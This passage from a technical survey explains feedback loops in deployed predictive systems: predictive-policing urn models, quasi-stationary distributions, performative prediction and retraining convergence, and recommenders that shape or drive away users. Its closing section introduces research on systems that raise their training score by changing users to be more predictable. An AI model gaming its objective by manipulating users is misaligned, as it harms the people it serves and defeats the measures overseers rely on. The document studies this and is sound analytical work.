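where pₘ is the probability of event m. The gap between the copies then shrinks on average, and so does the influence of the start. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (2020) restates a theorem that guarantees a unique long-run distribution when the controller and the filter that smooths its measurements are both linear and stable. Kungurtsev, Mareček and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles in the Presence of Non-linear Filters*, give conditions under which the result also holds for non-linear filters.

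*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) provides software that estimates C by simulation. But a simulation can try only some pairs of states, and the condition has to hold for all of them. The paper's model also assumes that people communicate with one another only in response to what the system broadcasts. Customers who warn their friends about a bad assistant would violate that assumption.

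### Patrols that create their own evidence

Some loops reinforce whatever happened first. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to places where the records show more crime. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the software draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. Each added red ball makes future visits to A more likely, and those visits can add more red balls.

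If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a limit that depends on chance and the starting records. Starting from one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Starting from 609 red and 379 black balls, the recorded incidents in two areas of Oakland, California, the share would nearly always settle between 58% and 65%. The software would keep sending more patrols to the area with more recorded incidents, even though crime was equally common in both. Each city using the software would settle into a stable pattern of patrols, but the pattern would differ between cities.

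If the crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime approaches 100% over time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. The urn approaches this limit extremely slowly. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, a calculation from average growth rates suggests that A's share would fall to 10% only after about three trillion recorded incidents.

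Patrols concentrate in one area much faster if old records lose their influence. In the Oakland simulations, the colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which area an officer visited, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The estimated rates of drug crime justified sending 57% of patrols to the first area, but within 1,000 simulated days nearly all of them went there. Once a colour disappears from the urn, the officer never visits the corresponding area again and so can't discover crime there.

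Reports from the public weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, with reported and discovered incidents weighted equally, A gets 46.4% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example and has 47.6% of the crime. Of the two Oakland areas, the one with more crime gets about 60% of patrols and has about 57% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports do not remove the distortion, but in these cases they remove most of it. The calculation assumes that people report crime at its true rate in both areas.

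Ensign and colleagues correct the distortion by discarding records. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the incidents discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates rather than the patrols. They applied this filter to the inputs of a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. The corrected ones still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

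A system that steers away from certain states leaves few records of them, so a reliability assessor can weight each record in inverse proportion to its probability of being collected. This recovers the relative frequency of events in different states if the probabilities are known and none of them is zero.

### Endless drift and slow convergence

A loop may also never settle because something in it keeps growing. Suppose that each demand adds a complaint to the assistant's backlog with probability 0.20 and, if there is a backlog, removes one with probability 0.25. The backlog then has a stationary distribution with an average of four complaints. If the two probabilities are swapped, the backlog grows without limit, by about 50 complaints per thousand demands. If a longer backlog makes failure more likely, the failure rate keeps rising, and early tests are of little help in predicting it for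 later years.

When the backlog is equally likely to grow or shrink, it keeps returning to zero, but the average time between returns is infinite. Lecture notes from the LTCC, a London centre that teaches mathematics to doctoral students, show the same for a random walk equally likely to go up or down. In practice a disk fills up or a customer gives up, so the number of states is finite and a stationary distribution exists, though under that distribution the loop may spend most of its time with a full disk.

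An ergodic loop can take longer to settle than the system stays in use. Suppose both transition probabilities in the calm and strained example were a thousand times smaller. The strained share would still be 1/11 and the long-run failure rate 0.001, but the effect of the starting state would take about 63,000 demands to halve. If the customers start calm and the owner replaces the assistant after 5,000 demands, there is a 99.5% chance that they stay calm throughout. The expected failure rate over those 5,000 demands is about 0.00012. The owner needs this figure rather than the long-run rate, along with the starting state it assumes.

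A loop is *metastable* if it stays in one region for a long time before moving to another. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in records of people learning with an AI system. A metastable loop can look settled because its failure rate may be steady for months.

### Irreversible states and quasi-stationary distributions

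A state is *absorbing* if the system can never leave it. Zhou and colleagues describe a lender that approves credit for everyone who has never defaulted and refuses everyone else, so a customer who defaults once can never borrow again. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file has also changed its environment permanently. If the loop has a finite number of states and can reach an absorbing state from any of them, it will eventually end up in one, as *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for the Voter Model on Complete Bipartite Graphs* (2020) notes. The stationary distribution then describes the loop only after it has entered an absorbing state.

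A *quasi-stationary distribution* describes the loop given that it has not yet been absorbed. *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024) traces the idea to Sewall Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies. A gene variant in a small population may eventually disappear, but its frequency can follow a stable distribution for a long time before that.

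Let Q be the table of transition probabilities among the states that are not absorbing. A quasi-stationary distribution ν satisfies

ν Q = γ ν

where γ is the probability of surviving one more step. Starting from ν, the probability of surviving k steps is γᵏ. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) notes that there is exactly one such distribution in the finite case. This needs the surviving states to be reachable from one another. If they are not, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, as *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) warns.

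To add an irreversible loss to the worked example, suppose each demand from strained customers has a 0.001 probability of making them leave permanently. They still calm down with probability 0.01. The strained share among surviving installations is then 8.4%, down from 9.1%, because only strained installations drop out. An assessor can report that the assistant fails on about 0.00093 of demands while the customers remain, and that the probability of losing them is about 0.000084 per demand. An installation therefore has a 92% chance of lasting 1,000 demands and a 43% chance of lasting 10,000.

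These figures are useful only if the loop settles well before the loss is likely to occur. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (2011) raises the same issue for populations facing extinction. This loop does settle in time, because the influence of its starting state halves about every 58 demands, while the average time to loss is about 11,900 demands. In *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains*, Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2024) extend quasi-stationary distributions to loops without an absorbing state. Their version describes a loop that has not yet reached its stationary distribution, so it suits metastable systems, but it requires a chain that behaves the same forwards and backwards in time.

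The failure rate among surviving installations can be badly misleading without the rate of loss. If strained customers left with probability 0.05 per demand instead of 0.001, only 1.7% of surviving installations would be strained at any time. The survivors' failure rate would fall from 0.00093 to 0.00026, which looks like an improvement, but the average installation would lose its customers after about 1,200 demands.

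## Retraining on data the model has influenced

A Markov chain with constant transition probabilities describes a loop only while the system in it stays fixed, and developers rarely leave predictive models fixed for long. They repeatedly fit new models to data collected after the previous model went into use. If the previous model influenced those data, the new one learns partly from its effects. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and those defaults go into the next model's training data.

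This month's failure rate is a poor guide to next year's unless the series of models settles down.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

Economists debated this problem long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave for prices in 1954 and Herbert Simon gave for elections the same year.

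A public forecast ŷ is a number between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The graph of R lies inside a square and runs from the left edge to the right edge. If R is continuous, the graph must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one correct public forecast exists.

Repeated retraining may not find a correct forecast even when one exists. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the share ŷ of drivers who will take the main road, and drivers avoid the road in proportion to the forecast, so that the share who actually take it is R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But if the service publishes each day's outcome as the next day's forecast, starting with 0.9, its forecasts will alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely.

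If drivers' response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if all the drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more and take it otherwise, every possible forecast is wrong.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D(θ) is the rule that gives the distribution of the data once model θ is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, for example by the square of its error. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

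PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in the formula for performative risk, as it did in the pfd formula for an endogenous profile. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the performative risk equals that pfd.

A model can be "best" in two senses. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

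An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A coin's bias depends on a feature x, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and on the model's own prediction. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, then when x is 1 the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.643, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.75, while the true probability is 0.675. But its prediction pushes the coin's bias further from even, which makes the coin more predictable, and its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model.

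Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that developers can check stability with existing data, by fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better than the current one. Developers can't check optimality this way, because the data don't show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

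### When repeated retraining converges

In the simplest form of retraining, each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this series converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance r apart, the resulting data distributions differ by at most εr. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

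The other two symbols describe the loss function. γ is its minimum curvature as the parameters vary, and the loss is *strongly convex* if γ is above zero. When γ is larger, the loss rises more steeply on either side of the best fit, so the best fit moves less when the data change. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters vary, and the loss is *smooth* if β is finite.

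The proof compares two models a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεr at any given point. Moving away from a best fit changes the slope by at least γ per unit of distance, so the best fits to the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together. After k rounds, a model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its starting value. The same kind of contraction makes the long-run behavior of an ergodic control loop independent of its starting state.

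Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a simulation based on real credit records. Loan applicants altered features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default, and the lender retrained its model on the altered records. The model converged within a few rounds when ε, the strength of the applicants' response to the model, was small, but it never converged when ε was large.

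Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may no longer be a contraction. If the loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, retraining may never converge, however small ε is, because a small change in the data can move the best fit a long way in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

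If the data change abruptly as the model changes, there may be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the model's parameter θ is at least 0.5 and always 1 when it is lower. Retraining with squared loss then makes θ alternate between 1 and 0. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common, because many institutions act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and students' actual chances jump at that cutoff.

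A stable model exists under much weaker conditions than retraining needs to converge to one. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex, its slope is bounded and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region.

### A stable point that retraining runs away from

Take the simplest possible case. A model predicts a single number θ, and the outcomes z follow a normal distribution with mean 1 + εθ and variance 1:

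z ~ N(1 + εθ, 1)

The loss is the squared error (z − θ)², for which γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is between −1 and 1. The best fit to any set of outcomes is their average, so each round of retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ

A stable model satisfies θ = 1 + εθ, so θ = 1/(1 − ε). When ε = 0.5, the stable model is θ = 2, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. When ε = 1.5, the stable model is θ = −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, moving further from −2. This happens even when retraining starts close to −2. Starting from −2.1 gives −2.15 and then −2.225, with the gap growing by half each time.

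If a prediction counts as a failure when it is off by more than 3, the failure rate at the stable point is 0.27% in both cases.

| Model in use | θ when ε = 0.5 | Failure rate | θ when ε = 1.5 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Second | 1 | 0.64% | 1 | 6.7% |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.36% | 2.5 | 22.7% |
| Fourth | 1.75 | 0.29% | 4.75 | 64.6% |

An assessor who tested only the first model could not tell the two cases apart.

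(At ε = 1 there is no stable model, and θ rises by 1 every round. At ε = −1.5 the series swings ever more widely around a stable point of 0.4.)

Every model in the table has a definite failure rate, including those in the series that diverges. If the developer stopped retraining and kept the fourth model, at 4.75, it would continue to fail 64.6% of the time, and an assessor could confirm this by sampling outcomes. This follows from the basic framework's assumption that D(θ) depends only on θ. The environment therefore reacts to each model "as if it were the first model deployed" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

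The framework assumes that each fixed model has its own settled operational profile, which is what a reliability assessor most needs to establish for a frozen system. The convergence theorem matters only for claims that cover a series of retrained models.

### When the data depend on earlier models

People remember. A loan applicant cannot rebuild a credit history overnight, and some applicants learn about a bank's new criteria much later than others. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let each round's data distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as on the model in use:

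dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In this version, even a frozen model may have no settled distribution. Suppose readers of an unchanging restaurant guide avoid whichever of its two top choices was crowded last week. The crowd then switches restaurants every week, which Brown and colleagues call "thrashing". A long-run average failure rate can still exist, as it did for the chain that switches state at every step, but a one-week test would measure only half the pattern.

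Brown and colleagues rule out thrashing by limiting how strongly each distribution depends on the previous one. The same number, ε, also limits how strongly it depends on the model. If ε is below 1, each fixed model has exactly one settled distribution, which the data approach from any starting state. The target of retraining is now a *stable pair*, meaning a distribution that stays the same while the model is in use and a model that best fits it.

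Memory makes convergence harder. In one of their examples the outcome is a single number,

dₜ = 1 + εdₜ₋₁ + εθₜ

and the loss is again the squared error. The memoryless theorem would allow any ε below 1. But retraining sets each model equal to the latest outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ, and the series converges only if ε is below 0.5.

With ε = 0.6, waiting for the data to settle before each retraining would not help. If θ stays fixed, the outcome settles at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4 = 2.5 + 1.5θ. A change in θ therefore moves the outcome by 0.6 times the change at first, but by 1.5 times once the data settle, the same strength that made the normal-distribution example diverge. A developer who measured the reaction after one round would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

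When users react slowly to a frozen model, early testing can also mislead an assessor. Brown and colleagues describe a population in which a fixed share of the data updates in each round. Suppose that each month 10% of the users who have not yet adapted to a new model do so. The model fails on 0.01% of demands from users who have not adapted and on 1% of demands from those who have. Its failure rate is 0.11% in the first month and 0.72% after a year, and it approaches 1% in the long run. Testing in the first month would therefore underestimate the long-run failure rate by a factor of about nine.

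When slow adaptation is the problem, the developer can keep the same model in use until everyone has adapted to it, then retrain. Brown and colleagues prove that this schedule also reaches a stable pair under conditions much like those for retraining every round. It generally takes more rounds of use, but it can need fewer retrainings when groups of users respond at different speeds.

### Just past the threshold

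The convergence theorem for the memoryless framework covers ρ < 1, where ρ is the ratio εβ/γ. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximately stable model in this framework is *PPAD-complete* even when ρ exceeds 1 by only a small multiple of the permitted error. It is therefore unlikely that any method can efficiently find a stable point in every case where retraining moves away from one.

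Finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. Both problems are complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find, and nobody knows an efficient method for either. In the quadratic, linear setting, if the permitted error is 0.001, finding a stable model is already this hard at about ρ = 1.07.

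Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient method that works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the permitted error. They also prove that a method that learns about the problem only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. This proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture about PPAD.

These are worst cases, and the normal-distribution example is not one of them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when the reaction is linear and does not change over time, three successive models are enough to locate the stable one. At ε = 1.5, the first three models are 0, 1 and 2.5. The second step is 1.5 times the first, which gives the strength of the feedback, so the stable model is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. The hard problems have many parameters that influence one another and must stay within fixed limits. Without those limits, finding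 the stable model under a linear reaction only requires solving a set of linear equations.

Hardt also shows how to make retraining converge when feedback is strong. In Hardt's main example a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. The true average watch time is

a · f*(x) + b · h(x)

where f*(x) is the quality of video x, which does not depend on the model, and h(x) is the predicted watch time, which matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If training adds a penalty of δ times the square of each prediction, every round gives

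new prediction = (a · f*(x) + b · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Retraining converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. Even without a penalty, retraining can recover a weak signal. If quality accounts for 10% of watch time and the platform's own prediction for 90%, the predictions approach true quality, but removing 99% of the initial error takes 44 rounds.

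When feedback is strong, the penalty can leave the model inaccurate even after retraining converges. In the normal-distribution example with ε = 1.5, a penalty of δ = 3 makes retraining converge to 0.4. Outcomes then average 1.6, so the model predicts 1.2 too low on average. It is off by more than 3 in 3.6% of cases, about 13 times as often as the stable model at −2. Anagnostides and colleagues also object that a stronger penalty may remove the meaningful stable points.

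The unpenalised model predicts watch times more accurately, but Hardt's penalised model ranks the videos better. The penalised predictions converge to a positive multiple of f*, so they put the videos in the right order. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, the unpenalised stable model is −2f*. It predicts the shortest watch times for the best videos, and the platform makes those predictions come true by hiding the videos. Which model fails less often therefore depends on whether a failure means an inaccurate watch time or a wrong ranking.

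### Stability from a mixture of models

Stable points may not exist, or may be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer pick at random from several models each time. A mixture of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

Farina and Perdomo obtain such a mixture from a *no-regret* algorithm, which updates a model after every data point. *Regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever data arrive. They prove that an equal mixture of all the models from the T rounds is stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the random data. The proof assumes a bounded loss but nothing about how the data depend on the model, so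 that dependence can be strong or discontinuous.

In the example where retraining alternated between 1 and 0, suppose the developer instead retrains on all the data so far, not only the latest. The models then predict 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and 1/2 is the single prediction with the lowest squared error on such data.

Farina and Perdomo's result extends to several developers whose models influence the same data, such as competing navigation apps. It requires only that each developer use a no-regret algorithm. Earlier work by Narang and colleagues required the squares of the developers' ratios εβ/γ to sum to less than 1. Four developers with a ratio of 0.6 each would break that condition, since their squares sum to 1.44.

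A mixture of this kind can require many models. With ordinary gradient descent and a convex loss, halving τ, the permitted distance from stability, takes four times as many deployments, and a social media platform might manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a second paper by the same two researchers, reduces the number to roughly d · log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters. Halving τ then adds on the order of d deployments.

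Farina and Perdomo's method deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses that slope to cut away part of the space of possible models. After enough cuts, it calculates how much weight each deployed model should have in the mixture. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is at most 1/d. If ρ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the weighted average, and that model is also stable. The loss has to be convex, and they give an example with a non-convex loss in which every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability. By this count, a model with millions of parameters would need millions of deployments.

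The method with few deployments applies only if the data have no memory, and Farina and Perdomo leave its extension to history-dependent data for future work. Their paper on online algorithms does cover such data, with no restriction on how each round's distribution depends on all the models used so far. What they prove there is weaker than the existence of a stable pair. The models form a *performatively stable sequence*, which means that

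average loss of the models used ≤ average loss of the best single fixed model + a term that shrinks to 0

with both averages taken over the data that the sequence itself produced.

The data in such a sequence may never settle. The fixed model in the comparison is judged only on how it would have done on data that other models produced, and different data would have arrived if the developer had used it from the start. The theorem also doesn't imply that any one of the models, once frozen, has a long-run failure rate. A developer can therefore have a proof of stability for a restaurant guide, or for a far more erratic system, while an assessor still has no distribution to sample from.

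### Changes that come from outside

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes each round's data as a mixture in which a share w comes from an outside distribution that may change over time, and the remaining 1 − w reacts to the model as in the basic framework. The stable point then moves from round to round, so retraining has to follow it.

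Outside data weaken the feedback. If w never falls below some minimum, retraining moves closer to the current stable point in every round provided that

ε < γ / ((1 − minimum w) · β)

In the squared-loss example, the limit is 1 when all the data react to the model, and it rises to about 1.67 when at least 40% of them come from outside. Lee and Zrnic then bound the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each round's stable model. The bound is proportional to the initial distance from the stable point plus the total distance the stable point travels. The average extra loss per round shrinks to zero if the outside data drift slowly and then stop, but if they change sharply in every round, the bound keeps growing and guarantees very little.

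Hardt found a similar result for changing conditions. As long as the feedback stays weak enough in every round, two series of models with different starting points grow ever closer together, even if neither settles. If the conditions repeat in a cycle, the models settle into a cycle too.

For example, suppose the average outcome alternates between 1 + 0.5θ in one round and 0.5θ in the next. Whatever the first model was, retraining ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3. Each model is trained on one kind of round and used in the other, so its prediction is always 2/3 away from the average outcome. Its predictions are off by more than 3 about 1.0% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a model that matched its own round. Although the model keeps changing, the failure rate is the same in every round, so an assessor could still state it with confidence.

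### Why a stable model may still fail often

Stability compares a model with its alternatives on one set of data. If those data are hard to predict, all the alternatives may be bad. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, split the average squared error for a yes-or-no outcome into two parts. If the outcome is "yes" with probability p, the error is

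(prediction − p)² + p(1 − p)

Retraining can correct a model's predicted probabilities, but errors due to chance remain. The stable model for the biased coin gave heads a probability of 0.643, which was exactly right, yet someone who used it to call each toss would still be wrong 35.7% of the time.

A stable model can also fail because its own influence has made the data harder to fit. Combining the normal-distribution example at ε = 1.5 with Lee and Zrnic's mixture gives a case where 60% of outcomes follow N(1 + 1.5θ, 1) and 40% follow N(1, 1) regardless of the model. The overall average is 1 + 0.9θ, and retraining converges, as their condition guarantees, to a stable model at θ = 10. At that point, the outcomes that react to the model average 16 and the others average 1. A prediction of 10 has the lowest mean squared error of any single prediction, but it is off by more than 3 in 99.9%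 of cases, compared with 2.3% for the first model, at θ = 0. The failure rate rose even though every round of retraining improved the fit to the latest data.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and its slope is never more than L, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where ε measures how strongly the model influences its data. A stable model is therefore close to optimal when ε is small. When ε is large, the bound rules out little, and Farina and Perdomo cite known examples in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

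The training loss may also be only weakly related to what counts as a failure. In the example where the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once θ reaches 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 or more can be read as a forecast of 1 and any lower prediction as a forecast of 0. Every model in the stable mixture then gives the wrong forecast every time. The convergence theorem doesn't apply when the failure count itself is the loss, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

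An assessor still has to sample demands from the stable model's own distribution and count the failures. If retraining produces the same model and the data distribution has stopped changing, a record of 4,602 demands without a failure remains valid after the next retraining, but if the models are still changing, each new one needs its own tests. In practice, training on a finite sample shifts the parameters a little each time, and some nuclear assessors would treat even a slightly changed model as a new program.

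## Recommender systems that shape what their users want

A recommender system chooses videos, articles or products, usually by predicting what each user will click on or watch. Each screen it has to fill with suggestions is one demand, and a simple definition of failure is that the user wants none of the suggestions.

A recommender system's behaviour can change its failure rate in three ways. The system collects reactions only to the items it showed, so a mistake can prevent it from collecting the evidence needed to correct that mistake. Repeated exposure may change what users like. Users who dislike their recommendations may leave, so later demands come only from those who stayed. The last two effects can occur even if the developer never retrains the system.

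### Learning only from what was shown

Suppose a viewer would enjoy 60% of documentaries and 50% of thrillers. The system shows one documentary, which the viewer happens to dislike, and a few thrillers, about half of which the viewer enjoys. If it always picks the genre with the better record, it will never show a documentary again. Its logs will correctly record a failure rate of about 50%, but they won't contain the data needed to discover that showing only documentaries would lower it to 40%. The police patrols in the urn model had the same problem.

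*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the feedback loop between recommendations and users' choices in isolation. Its 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, so any change in their behaviour must come from the recommendations. At each step, every user consumes one new item, chosen by its appeal and its place in the list. The simulation divides the appeal of the item in nth place by n^0.8, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it is more than six times as appealing.

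They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the benchmark was the overlap under the ideal recommender.

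When the developer trained a system once, overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. When the developer retrained at every step on all the data so far, every system except the random one pushed overlap above the benchmark, and the excess kept growing without benefiting users. The users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most, so an average failure rate would have hidden much of the harm.

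Chaney and colleagues point out that comparing recommenders on old logs favours those that resemble the recommender that produced the logs. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the logs to account for what users had been shown made the simulated users better off and less alike.

### Tastes that move with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the tastes themselves move. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on the item with probability

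1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

which is 50% when μ is 0 and 95% when μ is 3. In their simulations, a click adds a small amount δ to μ, and showing the item without getting a click subtracts δ. If δ is positive, people who like an item tend to click on it, and every click makes the next one more likely.

If δ is 0.01 and μ starts at 1 and grows at its average rate, it reaches 3 after the system has shown the item about 280 times. If an unclicked item counts as a failure, the failure rate falls from 27% to 5% over that period, although the system gets no better at finding things the user likes.

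Jiang and colleagues call an interest *weakly degenerate* if it eventually moves beyond every limit, and *strongly degenerate* if it also never comes back. Weak degeneracy requires only that an interest above some level always has a chance of moving further up, and that an interest below that level always has a chance of moving further down. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, at both extremes, the average step moves the interest further out by at least some fixed amount.

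Weak degeneracy is compatible with a stationary distribution. For example, the customer-service assistant's backlog averaged four complaints, but it would eventually exceed any given number. Strong degeneracy rules out a stationary distribution of interests, but the failure rate can still settle, because a user whose interest in an item grows without limit ends up clicking on it nearly every time.

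Real tastes may or may not reinforce themselves. In a simpler version of the model, interest μ changes at each step by kμ + b, where k and b are constants. If k is positive, interest nearly always grows or falls without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item, as it might for someone who tires of a song after hearing it too often.

In the main simulation, each system chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interests drifted fastest under a recommender that always picked the items with the largest δ, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly, two standard methods that try out uncertain items, and finally random choice. Under every system except the random one, recommendations soon narrowed to the same five items. Adding a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests sped up the drift, because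 the noise led it to items whose appeal grew more quickly. More noise slowed the drift again.

The most effective remedy was a steady supply of new items combined with continued random exploration. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows any one item. The two methods that explored, and random choice, then no longer drove interests to extremes over 10,000 steps, but the two recommenders with exact knowledge still did. In the model, items are unrelated and users do not influence one another. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a real platform cannot observe interests and would need a proxy for them.

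### Users who leave

A recommender can also appear to improve because it has driven away the people it served badly. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) divide users into groups and assume that groups receiving more accurate predictions grow relative to the others, perhaps because satisfied users invite their friends.

If a frozen model is right 95% of the time for group A and 85% of the time for group B, and the groups are the same size, its overall failure rate is 10%. If each group's size is then multiplied every month by a factor proportional to the model's accuracy for that group, the failure rate falls to 7.1% after one year and 5.6% after two. By then, group B has shrunk from half of the users to about 6%. The model's predictions haven't improved for either group, and its failure rate for a population with the original mix is still 10%.

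Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the model is frozen, overall accuracy never ends lower than it started, and in the long run only the group with the highest accuracy survives. They also consider a developer who always retrains to the most accurate model possible for the current users. A balance between groups may then exist, but any disturbance, however small, moves the population towards a single group.

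The proof uses the fact that any one model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so it changes linearly with the groups' shares of users. The best model's accuracy for each mix of users is the highest of many such straight lines, so it traces a convex curve. The curve's maximum is at an end, where one group makes up the whole population. Because groups with above-average accuracy grow, the population moves up the curve until it reaches an end. Each end is also performatively stable, since retraining there changes nothing.

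Real training falls short of this ideal, which can let groups coexist. In one experiment with a standard set of small photographs, group A supplied the original pictures and group B their mirror images. Accuracy was 93.5% when both groups were present in equal numbers and 92.6% when only one remained, because each group's pictures helped the model with the other's. The balance was still unstable. Saig and Rosenfeld stabilised it in simulation by reversing the imbalance in the training data. For example, if a group had grown from its target of 50% to 60%, they trained the model as if the group made up 40%. In another experiment, on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, the network memorised its training data and the two groups settled into a stable balance without intervention.

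These theorems establish where a population ends up but not how fast it gets there, and they don't cover newcomers who arrive for unrelated reasons. An assessor can guard against the effect by tracking everyone who was using the system at the start, including those who have since left.

### When training rewards changing the users

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a system to do the second. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes collisions rarer.

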